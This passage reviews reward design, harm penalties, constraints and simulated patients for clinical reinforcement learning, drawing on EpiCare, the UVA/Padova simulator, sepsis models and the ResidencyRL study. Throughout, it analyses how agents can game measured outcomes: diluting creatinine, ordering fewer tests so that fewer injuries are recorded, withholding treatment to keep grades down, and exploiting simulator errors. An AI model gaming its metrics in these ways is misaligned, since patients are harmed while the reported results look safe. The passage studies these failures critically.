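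The cause of an adverse event in a single patient is often impossible to determine. Under the eCFR rules, one case is enough evidence if the event is uncommon and strongly linked to drugs, as angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin) is. If the disease itself often causes the event, the evidence must show that it occurs more often in the treated group than in a control group. A penalty that covers only events attributed to the drug can therefore miss harm the drug caused. The FDA thought most of the deaths in the tigecycline trials came from the infection, so a doctor judging them one at a time would probably have blamed the drug for few of them.

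A simulator offers a better way to attribute harm, because it can run the same patient twice, with and without the drug. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses a version of this to reward an agent that advises simulated people with diabetes. For each insulin dose or meal the agent proposes, a simple model predicts blood glucose over the next two hours with and without it, and part of the agent's reward is the predicted reduction in risk. This part therefore doesn't penalize the agent for high readings that would have happened anyway. But rapid-acting insulin works for about four hours, so the two-hour prediction misses some of the low readings that a dose causes.

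### Definitions a program can compute

| Event | Rule | A way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | Creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times baseline within 7 days | Extra fluid dilutes creatinine |
| Low blood glucose | Below 70 mg/dL, or below 54 for a more dangerous low | One faulty reading counts, unless the rule requires about 15 minutes below the threshold |
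| Severe drug reaction | A new event of grade 3 or higher after the first dose | Some grades depend on how doctors respond |

Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The kidney rule comes from KDIGO, an international guideline group, whose full definition also includes low urine output. An agent that controls fluids can dilute creatinine and so lower the reading. Suppose a patient with 40 litres of body water retains another 6, and creatinine would otherwise have risen from 1.0 to 1.4. It will read about 1.2 instead, and the rise will be too small to count.

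The rule can also flag injuries that didn't happen. If a patient with chronic kidney disease has a steady creatinine of 3.0, and readings vary by 5%, the second of two readings will be at least 0.3 higher about 8% of the time. The same variation around a creatinine of 1.0 would almost never trigger the rule. Abnormal starting values also complicate grading, one of the problems that version 6.0 of the CTCAE addresses, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*.

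Dennis and Fawcett (2026) note in *CTCAE v6.0* that trial programmers often compute the grades of laboratory results automatically. A simulator can do the same, but the designer has to specify the CTCAE version, because a platelet count of 20,000 is grade 3 in version 6.0 and was grade 4 in version 5.0.

Prescribing can change other grades too, a weakness they share with the SOFA circulation score. Heart failure with mild symptoms is grade 1 if nobody starts or steps up treatment, and grade 2 if a doctor does so outside hospital. An agent that loses points for grade 2 events could keep the grade down by leaving the patient untreated.

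### Penalties

Suppose an adverse event costs 50 points and a treatment causes it in 1% of patients. The average cost is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so an agent that maximises its average score will give the treatment for a benefit worth 1 point. It would refuse only if the penalty were above 100. In general, an agent accepts a risk when

$$\text{gain} > \text{probability of the event} \times \text{penalty}$$

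The penalty sets how much benefit is needed to offset a harm, and the designer has to choose it. In CAMERA2, adding a second antibiotic reduced persistent infection from 20% to 11% but raised kidney injury from 6% to 23%. If clearing the blood of infection earns 10 points, the reduction is worth an average of 0.9 points per patient, while the second antibiotic adds 0.17 kidney injuries per patient. An agent would therefore add it unless the penalty for a kidney injury were more than about 5.3 points.

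Few designers could say with confidence whether the penalty for a kidney injury should be 4 points or 8. The right number also changes whenever they rescale another part of the reward. If the penalty is far too high, the agent scores best by withholding treatments that patients need.

### Limits

A limit lets the designer specify an acceptable rate of harm instead of a price. The agent then solves

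$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes under that policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $c_t$ is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. If the event can happen only once per patient, $d = 0.01$ means that at most 1% of patients may have it. Kwon and colleagues give a more general form that also discounts the harms. Discounting them can be a mistake when steps are short. With one step every five minutes and a discount factor of 0.99, a harm 24 hours away counts for only about 6% of its full weight.

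Many algorithms enforce the limit through a penalty $\lambda$ that training adjusts automatically:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured event rate} - d)\big)$$

$\lambda$ rises when events are more frequent than the limit allows and falls when they are rarer, at a speed set by the step size $\eta$. With a 10% limit on kidney injury in the CAMERA2 example, $\lambda$ would settle near 5.3, and the agent would give the second antibiotic to about 24% of patients, which brings the injury rate to exactly 10%. It would do this even if doctors thought the drug wasn't worth the kidney damage, because an agent will let injuries rise to the limit if allowing more of them increases its reward.

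Because the limit applies to an average, it can allow very uneven risks. A 1% limit permits a policy under which every patient faces a 1% risk, but also one under which one patient in 50 faces a 50% risk and the rest face none. A treatment that kills one patient in 1,000 would also be well within the limit. Separate limits for deaths and for vulnerable groups help, but it is hard to check whether a policy meets a limit on deaths that is low enough to be useful.

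Weighting events by severity doesn't solve this. Kwon and colleagues count points against their agent at every five-minute step when glucose is too low or too high, and limit the total to 100 in a simulated day. By their formula, a steady glucose of 50 mg/dL adds 1.19 points per step. A patient could therefore spend seven hours at 50, a level that can cause confusion or seizures, without breaking the limit, as long as the rest of the day added no points. A steady 300 adds nearly twice as many points as a steady 50, although the low reading is much more urgent.

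### Limits on patients the agent has not met

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether a policy that is safe for one simulated patient is safe for another. They used ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults in three settings: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. For each age group and setting, they used one patient to train eight algorithms that enforce limits, then tested the resulting policies on the other nine patients in the group.

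They judged the results by time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and by a risk index that rises as glucose moves towards dangerous levels. Their examples of acceptable control were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both on the training patients, with 83% to 89% of time in range. On new patients, those seven missed both, as time in range fell to between 74% and 78% and the risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm failed on both groups of patients.

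This happened even though the simulator blocks insulin doses when glucose is below 70 and makes a patient with low glucose accept any meal the agent recommends. Training on many patients instead of one would probably help a policy transfer better. But the new patients came from the same simulator and differed only in characteristics such as weight and sensitivity to insulin, and real patients will differ in more ways.

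### Bans

A ban rules out an action regardless of its expected benefit. It makes most sense when doctors already know that the action is dangerous, the harm is grave or irreversible, and a reasonable alternative exists. For example, a ban could stop an agent from giving penicillin to a patient with a confirmed history of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, to the drug. The agent shouldn't have to learn this rule from simulated deaths, and a high enough reward shouldn't override it.

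A designer can ban actions but not outcomes, because no policy can guarantee that a septic patient's kidneys will not fail. Banning every action that carries any risk of kidney injury would rule out most treatment.

Bans can also move the harm elsewhere. Kwon and colleagues put a set of fixed rules around their trained policies. The rules block insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, force the patient to take sugar below 70, and usually force an insulin dose above 250. They compared this with a filter that forecasts glucose for each candidate action and steers the policy away from those likely to end badly. For one algorithm, PPO-Lag, the results on new patients with type 1 diabetes were:

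| | No protection | Fixed rules | Forecasting filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 78.7% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Low-glucose events | 13.3% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| High-glucose events | 2.0% | 14.2% | 2.4% |
| Risk index | 5.49 | 9.35 | 3.90 |

The percentages in each column don't add up to 100, so the event figures are not just the time out of range. The fixed rules prevented most low-glucose events but caused so many high-glucose events that overall risk rose. Kwon and colleagues blame the blocked insulin and forced doses that overshot and then required more sugar. An evaluator who looked only at low glucose would have preferred the rules.

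The forecasting filter makes a risky action less likely but doesn't rule it out. At its weakest setting, an action that the policy would have chosen 90% of the time can still go ahead about 6% of the time. The filter also relies on a forecasting model that learned from the same simulator, so it is unclear how well the filter would work on real people.

### Rare events and EpiCare

A run with no adverse events proves less than it seems to. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent episodes is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

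$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If 300 episodes pass without an adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the upper 95% bound. That bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without an event.

Rare adverse events, like rare deaths, give GRPO little to learn from. If an event occurs in 1% of runs, 92% of groups of eight runs contain no such event.

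*EpiCare*, a 2024 benchmark by Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, tests trained policies on eight fictitious diseases, each with 16 hidden states, 16 treatments and 8 symptoms. The agent sees the symptoms and can try up to eight treatments. Remission earns 64 points. An adverse event, which happens when any symptom reaches its extreme, subtracts 64 points and ends the episode. Treatments and continuing symptoms carry smaller penalties. The published scores are rescaled so that the maximum is 100 and an adverse event subtracts 100.

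The policies learned from 131,072 simulated trial patients per disease. Hargrave and colleagues compared them with a "standard of care" that imitates a clinician who knows how well each treatment works on average, adjusts to the patient's response, and avoids treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom. They recorded safety and speed of recovery separately from the reward:

| Policy | Average score | Patients reaching remission | Treatments until remission | Adverse events per 10,000 episodes |
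|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | −0.1 | 47% | 4.0 | 55 |
| Standard care | 39.3 | 72% | 3.4 | 31 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 2.7 | 25 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 2.4 | 22 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 2.4 | 20 |

DQN is a basic form of Q-learning with a neural network. IQL and CQL are versions designed not to overrate treatments with little data behind them. All three beat standard care on every measure. DQN scored higher than IQL but caused more adverse events, which is a good reason to report scores and adverse events separately.

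The penalty had almost no influence on the scores. At 31 events per 10,000 episodes, a 100-point penalty lowers the average by 0.31 points, and at 20 events it lowers it by 0.20. The difference accounts for about a tenth of a point of the 39-point gap between standard care and CQL. The penalty's small effect also helps explain why more training data greatly improved the scores but barely reduced adverse events. Hargrave and colleagues point out that the methods maximise average reward and have no special feature for avoiding harm. A much bigger penalty would affect the scores more, though they suspect that large positive and negative rewards also distort estimates of a policy's value made from old records.

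CQL's patients had fewer adverse events because they recovered sooner and so needed fewer treatments. Patients who never reach remission receive all eight treatments, so the published averages imply about 2.7 treatments per patient under CQL and 4.7 under standard care. That works out at roughly 7.5 adverse events per 10,000 treatments for CQL and 6.6 for standard care. Hargrave and colleagues take the lower event rates as a sign that the trained policies can avoid dangerous treatments, but CQL's individual treatments were no safer. Patients still benefit from needing fewer treatments, but that benefit would disappear in a chronic disease that treatment controls without curing.

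An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 31 adverse events per 10,000 episodes requires about 33,000 test episodes per policy. Hargrave and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each of four trained copies in each of eight diseases, or 32,000 per method, which is just about enough for the overall comparison. CQL had fewer events than standard care in seven of the diseases and the same number in the eighth. A single run of 1,000 episodes would have been nearly useless, since at CQL's rate about one such run in seven contains no adverse events.

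### Harms that nobody measures

An agent that orders tests affects how many of the harms it causes are recorded. Suppose 10% of patients suffer a kidney injury. If the agent tests often enough to catch 90% of these injuries, the recorded rate is 9%. If it tests less and catches 40%, the recorded rate is 4%. With a penalty of 50 points per recorded injury, testing less raises the average score by 2.5 points without preventing any injuries. A more careful agent with a true rate of 6% that still caught 90% of injuries would record 5.4%, and would receive a larger average penalty than the agent that tests less.

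As with cultures and blood pressure readings, the program can score the simulated patient's true condition, or the designer can fix the testing schedule in advance. Evaluators who work from hospital records can't do either, but they can report the number of creatinine tests per patient alongside the injury rate.

Access to the patient's true state reveals only the harms that someone programmed into the simulator. In EpiCare, every adverse event is a symptom reaching its extreme, so a treatment can't kill without warning as encainide did. The diabetes simulator ends an episode early only if glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 600, and a real person would probably be unconscious or dead well before reaching 10. In ResidencyRL, the episode ends when the agent closes the encounter, so its management plan can't harm the simulated patient.

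Running more episodes doesn't reveal harms that the simulator leaves out. If it doesn't include allergic reactions, a million episodes will produce none, and the upper bound of three in a million on their rate applies only to simulated patients who can't have them.

### Counting harmful actions instead

Some projects avoid these problems by scoring the agent's actions instead of the patient's outcome, as with SepsisAgent's rate of extreme doses. A 2025 workshop paper, *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations*, reports that its agent avoided over 96% of harmful actions and took 75% of the clinically indicated ones. The agent reads clinical text and physiological measurements, and a filter removes clinically infeasible actions before the agent chooses one.

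The meaning of the 96% depends on what counted as harmful. If it comes from a list of forbidden actions for each case, an agent that did nothing would score 100%, even though failing to give antibiotics to someone with sepsis can be as deadly as giving the wrong drug. The 75% figure shows that the agent did act, but also that it missed a quarter of what patients needed. The filter may also account for some of the 96%, if it blocked harmful choices before the agent could make them.

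The figure is also a share of actions, not of patients. If a case offered 25 harmful actions, an agent that avoided 96% of them would still take one. The share of patients who received at least one harmful action would be more informative, especially if needless blood tests were counted separately from fatal overdoses.

The agent tended to work through a checklist, favouring completeness over efficiency. A needless scan or blood test can cause harm through a false alarm or the treatment that follows, but a list of obviously dangerous actions would probably not include it. The agent was also less safe with older patients, who are more likely to have failing kidneys and to take several drugs that interact. An action that is harmless at 40 can be dangerous at 85, so the definition of harm has to depend on the patient as well as the action.

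## Building a simulated patient that can produce the outcome

Penalizing kidney injury requires a simulated patient whose creatinine rises when treatment damages the kidneys, and rewarding survival requires one who can die from bad decisions. Designers produce these responses with physiological equations, hand-written rules, models fitted to hospital records, or a language model that plays the patient.

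### Equations of physiology

The best-established simulated patient has type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes too little insulin to control blood glucose. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built the UVA/Padova simulator from equations that describe how glucose moves through the stomach, gut, blood and tissues, and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood. The program takes meals and insulin doses as inputs and solves the equations in small time steps.

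The Bergman minimal model, which *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* names as the basis of another simulator, is simple enough to show how a step works:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(p + X)\,G + p\,G_b + M$$

Here $G$ is blood glucose, $G_b$ is the level it drifts back to without food or extra insulin, $p$ is how fast it drifts, $X$ is the current effect of insulin, and $M$ is glucose arriving from a meal. Take a patient with $G = 200$ mg/dL, $G_b = 110$, and $p$ and $X$ both 0.01 per minute. Without a meal, glucose falls by 0.02 × 200 − 0.01 × 110 = 2.9 mg/dL a minute, so it will be about 14 lower in five minutes. (The figures are invented.)

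A virtual patient is one set of values for constants such as $p$. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes how the UVA/Padova team drew values for 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children from distributions for real people with the disease. The team also modelled the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps.

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas software, which reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. The acceptance also covers tests of some modified insulins and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. A controller that passes in simulation still has to be safe in people, so Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) overstate the approval when they call the simulator an approved replacement for clinical trials in their survey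 of the field, *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in patients, and describes the simulator as useful for ruling out bad designs and testing extreme situations. The simulator can run a day of treatment in under two seconds.

The simulator returns the patient's glucose level at every moment, so a designer can compute time in range or count dangerous lows, but it doesn't return the blindness or kidney failure that poor control causes decades later.

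Researchers check the simulator against glucose traces from real patients. One such comparison exposed a flaw in the 2008 and 2013 versions, in which the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains. Real people respond to insulin differently over the day, and their glucose often rises before they wake. Training on those versions did not reward an agent for treating breakfast differently. A 2017 version added the daily rhythm, but not every project uses it. The commercial version in *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* has 33 virtual patients and no daily rhythm, which the study acknowledges as a limit when simulating several meals.

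Glucose is unusually easy to model with equations. A sensor measures it every few minutes, food and insulin explain most of its rise and fall, and researchers can trace it through the body using labelled glucose. The most important short-term harms are glucose levels that are too low or too high. Sepsis has none of these advantages. Its course depends on the germ, the immune response and several failing organs, and hospitals can't measure most of what drives it.

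Equations for sepsis therefore tend to cover only part of the disease. *G-Net* (2020), which tests a method for predicting treatment effects, simulates the circulation and represents sepsis as a fall in blood vessel resistance. At each step the patient has a 5% chance of a crisis, which is equally likely to be sepsis or bleeding. Sepsis multiplies resistance by 0.7 or less, and treatment either adds blood volume or raises resistance, with a target MAP of 65. This is enough to test a prediction method, but an agent trained on it would learn nothing about antibiotics, because the simulation contains no infection. Since the simulated disease consists only of low resistance, any drug that narrows the vessels reverses it, and 546C88 would have looked close to a cure.

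### Hand-written causal models

A designer can also skip the physiology and write down directly what each treatment does. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a sepsis patient with four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. Each has a few levels, such as low, normal and high. At every step the agent turns antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator on or off, which gives eight possible actions, and each change shifts certain vital signs with fixed probabilities. For example, *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists rules under which stopping antibiotics can turn a normal heart rate high and stopping the ventilator can turn normal oxygen low.

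The patient dies when three or more of the four vital signs are abnormal, and is discharged when all four are normal and every treatment is off. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if the episode reaches 20 steps without either. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

These rules have obvious weaknesses as a model of real patients. Death depends only on vital signs, so no drug can kill by another route, as encainide did. Nobody fitted the rules to patient data, so there is no prediction error to measure. But the simulated patient has only 1,440 possible states, so a designer can calculate the best policy exactly and check whether an agent finds it. Researchers still use the simulator for this sort of test, as in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026).

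The simulator's usual name, Gumbel-Max, comes from Oberst and Sontag's method for replaying a patient under a different treatment. The difficulty is luck. If a patient recovers on a vasopressor and dies in a second run without it, the second run may simply have had worse random draws. The method gives each possible next state $j$ a random number $g_j$ and picks the state with the highest total:

$$\text{next state} = \arg\max_j \big(\log p_j + g_j\big)$$

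where $p_j$ is the probability of state $j$ under the chosen treatment, and the $g_j$ follow a Gumbel distribution, which makes each state come up with exactly its right probability. A replay keeps the $g_j$ and changes only the $p_j$. Suppose blood pressure becomes normal with probability 0.7 on the drug and 0.2 without it, and otherwise stays low. With draws of 0.5 for normal and 0.1 for low, the totals on the drug are 0.14 and −1.10, so pressure becomes normal. Without the drug the same draws give −1.11 and −0.12, and it stays low. For this patient the drug made the difference. With a draw of 2.5 for normal, pressure would have recovered either way.

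This kind of replay depends on an assumption about how chance affects each patient, which no data can test. Oberst and Sontag show that other assumptions fit the same probabilities but give different answers for individual patients. They recommend using replays to find cases for a doctor to review.

Their experiment shows why someone should look. They generated 1,000 records of patients treated by a nearly ideal clinician, hid glucose and diabetes, and fitted a new patient model to the remaining data. Then they computed the best policy for that model and ran it in the original simulator.

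| Average reward | Fitted model's prediction for the new policy | New policy's true result | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose and diabetes hidden | 0.81 | −0.27 | 0.31 |
| Nothing hidden | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.31 |

The fitted model predicted far more discharges than deaths, but the policy actually produced more deaths than discharges. Replays of individual patients showed that the policy stopped treatment when the three vital signs other than glucose were normal, even if glucose was dangerously low. It did so because patients in the records with those three signs normal usually went home when treatment stopped. In the second row, where every variable was visible, the prediction was still badly wrong, probably because 1,000 patients are too few to estimate 1,440 states with eight actions each.

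Another weakness of hand-written simulators is that their designers build in the treatments they already believe in, which Liventsev and colleagues call confirmation bias. Virtu-ALS, a program for teaching emergency care, is an extreme case. If the student departs from the standard protocol, the program records a mistake and doesn't carry out the action. An agent can therefore learn the protocol but can't find out whether something else works better.

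### Models learned from hospital records

Most simulated sepsis patients are based on records of real ones. Researchers fit a model that predicts a patient's next state from their history and treatment. The model can predict anything the records contain, including lactate, SOFA and death. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) sorts patients from the MIMIC-III database into 716 states and uses a table of the probabilities of moving between them under each dose. Other projects use neural networks. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) compresses each patient's irregularly timed measurements into a hidden state and predicts how it will change. Its agent trains first on a mixture of real and predicted steps, and then on entirely simulated patients, for whom the model also predicts the rewards.

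Such a model learns what happened after each treatment, which can differ greatly from what the treatment caused. Doctors give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die. In the following invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, and a higher dose reduces each patient's risk of death by a fifth.

| | Deaths on lower dose | Deaths on higher dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
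| Mild shock | 50 of 500 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| All patients | 100 of 600 (17%) | 128 of 400 (32%) |

A model that omits severity reflects only the bottom row, where the death rate is nearly twice as high at the higher dose. An agent trained on that model would learn to withhold a drug that saves lives. The error comes from confounding, since severity affects both the dose and the outcome. Ten times as many records would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

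Including severity solves the problem in this table, but a database holds only part of what doctors act on. It may not record that a nurse noticed mottled skin or that a surgeon knew an operation went badly. Time steps can also hide the order of events. If pressure drops and the doctor raises the dose within the same four hours, the record can show both changes without showing that the drop came first. Confounding also makes stopping treatment look beneficial, since doctors stop it in people who are recovering. The patient model that Wu and colleagues built for SepsisAgent is vulnerable to the same errors.

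### GYMIC and rare treatments

GYMIC, the sepsis simulator described in *Sepsis World Model* (2019), shows what happens when a treatment appears in only a few records. It represents a patient by 46 measurements from the MIMIC database and offers 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid. A neural network predicts the patient's next state. The reward is a commonly used combination of survival and changes in SOFA and lactate.

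Liventsev and colleagues report that experiments by GYMIC's developers point to extreme overfitting. A few treatments occurred only a handful of times in the data and were always followed by a good outcome, so in the simulator they became "silver bullets" that guaranteed success. In a real hospital they may be very dangerous. The developers tried representing the patient's state differently, but the problem remained. They also proposed penalizing strong doses. Liventsev and colleagues consider this confirmation bias too, but necessary in the circumstances.

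Some rare treatments will almost inevitably look like cures by chance. If 80% of patients survive whatever they receive, a treatment given to three people has a 51% chance (0.8³) of a perfect record. A model with hundreds of rare combinations will contain many of these apparent cures, and an agent that searches for the highest return will find them. This search makes the errors matter more than they would in ordinary prediction, where a few wrong estimates among thousands have little effect.

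One remedy is to pull estimates from small groups towards the average. Suppose the designer adds 20 imaginary patients with 80% survival to every treatment's record. A treatment with three survivors out of three then has 19 out of 23, or 83%. One with 180 survivors out of 200 has 196 out of 220, or 89%, and rightly ranks higher. Oberst and Sontag made a stricter assumption, that any action missing from their records leads to death. Their policy avoided such actions but still failed for other reasons.

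### A ventilator simulator built from similar patients

Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, simulate a patient's response using patient records, rather than relying on a neural network's prediction for an unfamiliar treatment. The simulated patient has a heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and the agent sets the oxygen fraction and the ventilator's breathing rate every hour. To find the next state, the program looks up the 100 most similar moments in the records, judged by the last three hours, age and sex. It keeps those where doctors chose the same settings as the agent and uses what happened to those patients next. If doctors chose those settings in none of the 100, the program flags the action as anomalous, subtracts points and ends the episode.

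A doctor can trace any simulated response back to real patients, which is a clear advantage over GYMIC. But one matching patient out of 100 is enough to avoid the flag, so a milder form of the silver bullet can remain. Chang and Kuo acknowledge that the data are sparse, with 368,169 recorded steps for about 50 trillion possible observations.

The agent's goal was to get patients ready to come off the ventilator. In the most severe test cases, a standard algorithm called Double DQN met the readiness criteria in 95% of episodes, after 16 hours on average. The comparison policy, which chose each action as often as doctors did, met them in 39%, after 55 hours.

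The gap is probably exaggerated. The criteria require an oxygen saturation of at least 88% on an oxygen fraction of 50% or less, and the agent sets the oxygen fraction. It can therefore meet half of that condition by lowering the fraction, and the other half depends on whether the simulated saturation then stays high enough. Doctors mostly turn oxygen down in patients whose lungs are improving. The simulator has no measurement of the lungs beyond saturation and breathing rate, so the "similar" patients who received less oxygen were probably healthier than the one being simulated. The simulator also models patients only until they are ready to have the tube removed, so it can't show whether they would breathe unaided afterward, and it doesn't model death.

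Two policies can also earn similar average rewards while behaving very differently. For severe patients from a second database, an algorithm called SAC scored −19.8, meeting the criteria in only 7% of episodes and taking an anomalous action in 69%. The policy based on doctors' choices scored −19.4, though it met the criteria in 37% of episodes and took an anomalous action in 3%. A policy loses points for every hour the patient spends on the ventilator, so a long unsuccessful course scores about as badly as ending the episode with an action no doctor took.

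### Patients played by a language model

A language model can play a patient who describes symptoms, forgets things and argues. ResidencyRL, which Liévin and colleagues at Google published in August 2026, is the most complete example of training on such patients. It uses a language model's grade in place of the effects of treatment.

The training set has 49,870 ordinary telehealth cases covering 81 complaints, 5,000 in which the patient holds back a crucial fact, and 2,583 adversarial ones, such as a patient who plays down a heart attack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases, drawing on a database that links symptoms to diseases, and another model call rejected or corrected incoherent ones. In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if the agent asks directly. She started the pill, lisinopril, two weeks earlier, and it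 is causing the swelling.

Liévin and colleagues trained Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent and also used it to simulate the patient. The patient answers one question at a time, usually in under 50 words, and never sees the agent's reasoning or the scoring rules. Before each reply, the simulator checks its draft for eleven known faults, including excessive cooperation and physiological inconsistency. The agent can exchange up to 60 messages and make eight tool calls. It has tools to read the chart and submit a diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, an urgency level, a management plan, a summary for the patient and a clinical note. A final call closes the encounter.

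Gemini 3.1 Pro then grades the encounter against the case file. It scores most items from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

| Part of the reward | Weight | What the judge looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 3/9 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
| Diagnosis | 2/9 | Correct diagnosis and sensible alternatives |
| History-taking | 1/9 | Symptoms, medicines, social history, exposures |
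| Communication | 1/9 | Rapport, gathering information, response to emotions |
| Documentation | 1/9 | Nine qualities of the clinical note |
| Style | 1/9 | Natural questions, no repetition, a proper ending |

The program multiplies the weighted average by 3 and subtracts penalties, so the reward runs from −3 to 3. The agent loses 3 points for a contraindicated action, 2 for inventing clinical information, 2 for revealing the clinicians' internal plan to the patient, and 1 for other safety problems. It loses 0.5 for each formatting error and 0.5 for failing to close the encounter. The penalty for a long conversation is 0.1 at 30 turns and rises to 1 at 40. In adversarial cases the agent also loses 3 points each for missing a warning sign, setting the urgency too low, or taking an action the case specifically forbids, and 2 for omitting a critical question.

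The weights give an agent little direct incentive to choose the right drug. Treatment is one of six items in the management plan and carries a tenth of the plan's weight, so moving it from worst to best adds 3 × 3/9 × 1/10 = 0.1 points, slightly less than the 0.11 for responding well to emotions. A bad treatment would also lower the safety and overall scores, which together carry half the plan's weight, so the full difference is larger. Total penalties are capped at 3 points, so an agent that has taken one contraindicated action loses no more points for a second.

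Training used GRPO. These are the main automated results:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good diagnosis, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Management plan, ordinary cases (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.52 |
| Missed a critical question, adversarial cases | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign, adversarial cases | 45.5% | 31.5% |
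| Contraindicated action, adversarial cases | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Urgency set too low, adversarial cases | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Management reasoning over three visits, outside benchmark | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Correct diagnosis, cases from real hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |

The agent improved most at asking questions. Its typical conversation grew from 18 turns to 23, and its score for social history doubled from a very low 1.31 to 2.64. It missed questions and warning signs much less often after training, though it still missed a warning sign in nearly a third of adversarial cases. Chance could explain the changes in contraindicated actions, urgency and the hospital-record diagnoses.

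Doctors, like the judge, generally preferred the trained agent. In 97 pairs of conversations, with the order and identity of the agents concealed, they preferred it overall in 87.6%, its information gathering in 90.7% and its management plan in 75.3%. They mostly saw no difference in the plans' safety. But even where doctors did not prefer the trained agent, its median gain on a similar automated rubric was 0.31 points, compared with 0.61 where they did. Liévin and colleagues attribute the automated scores' bias towards the trained agent to its training against similar graders.

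A rubric of this kind can teach anything that the judge can recognise from the transcript and the case file. That includes skills whose absence harms patients, such as asking for the name of the pill, sending the woman with swollen lips to an emergency department, and writing a note that matches the conversation.

The agent can't learn from a judge's grade what happens to the patient next. The woman's throat doesn't close if the agent misses the lisinopril, and her lips don't return to normal if it stops the drug, because its choice changes only the grade. The agent can't practice noticing that a treatment has failed, or adjusting a dose after a test, because no test results come back. It also can't discover a treatment that works better than the one the judge is set up to reward.

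### Checks before training

Low prediction error over a single step is weak evidence that a simulator is fit for training. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, fit a simulated patient by its one-step error and limit each measurement to moving 5% of its range per step. The limit keeps long runs stable, but blood pressure then needs at least eight steps to fall from the middle of its range to a tenth of the way up, so the simulated patient can't collapse suddenly. They then test their policies in the same fitted model, so exploiting the model's errors can't lower a policy's score.

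Small errors can also add up. A model that overestimates MAP by 1 mmHg per four-hour step will look accurate after one step but could be 20 mmHg too high after 80 hours. A better test starts from patients outside the training data, applies the treatments they actually received, and compares the predictions with their records after 4, 24 and 80 hours. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics of the AI Clinician, reports a check over whole episodes. The model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and 22.5% did. But a table of transition counts almost automatically reproduces the death rate of the patients it was built from when it also copies their doctors' choices, so this check doesn't test the model's predictions under any other treatment.

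Checking a model against known drug effects is a quick way to test whether confounding has distorted it. If a designer raises only the noradrenaline dose for one simulated patient, holding the random draws fixed, mean arterial pressure should rise. Insulin should lower glucose, and stopping antibiotics on the first day of bacterial sepsis should not improve survival. The designer should run these tests separately in mild and severe cases, because a model that is right on average can still be wrong about the sickest patients.

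A randomised trial is a harder and more useful test, because random assignment removes the confounding. The result of the SEPSISPAM trial, for example, is compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer deaths on the higher blood pressure target to 9 points more. A designer can simulate thousands of patients under each target and check whether the difference in deaths falls in that range. If the simulator predicts 10 points fewer deaths on the higher target, it has probably learned that healthy people have higher blood pressure. The trial must not have influenced how anyone built or tuned the simulator. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, whose training data may include the published result.

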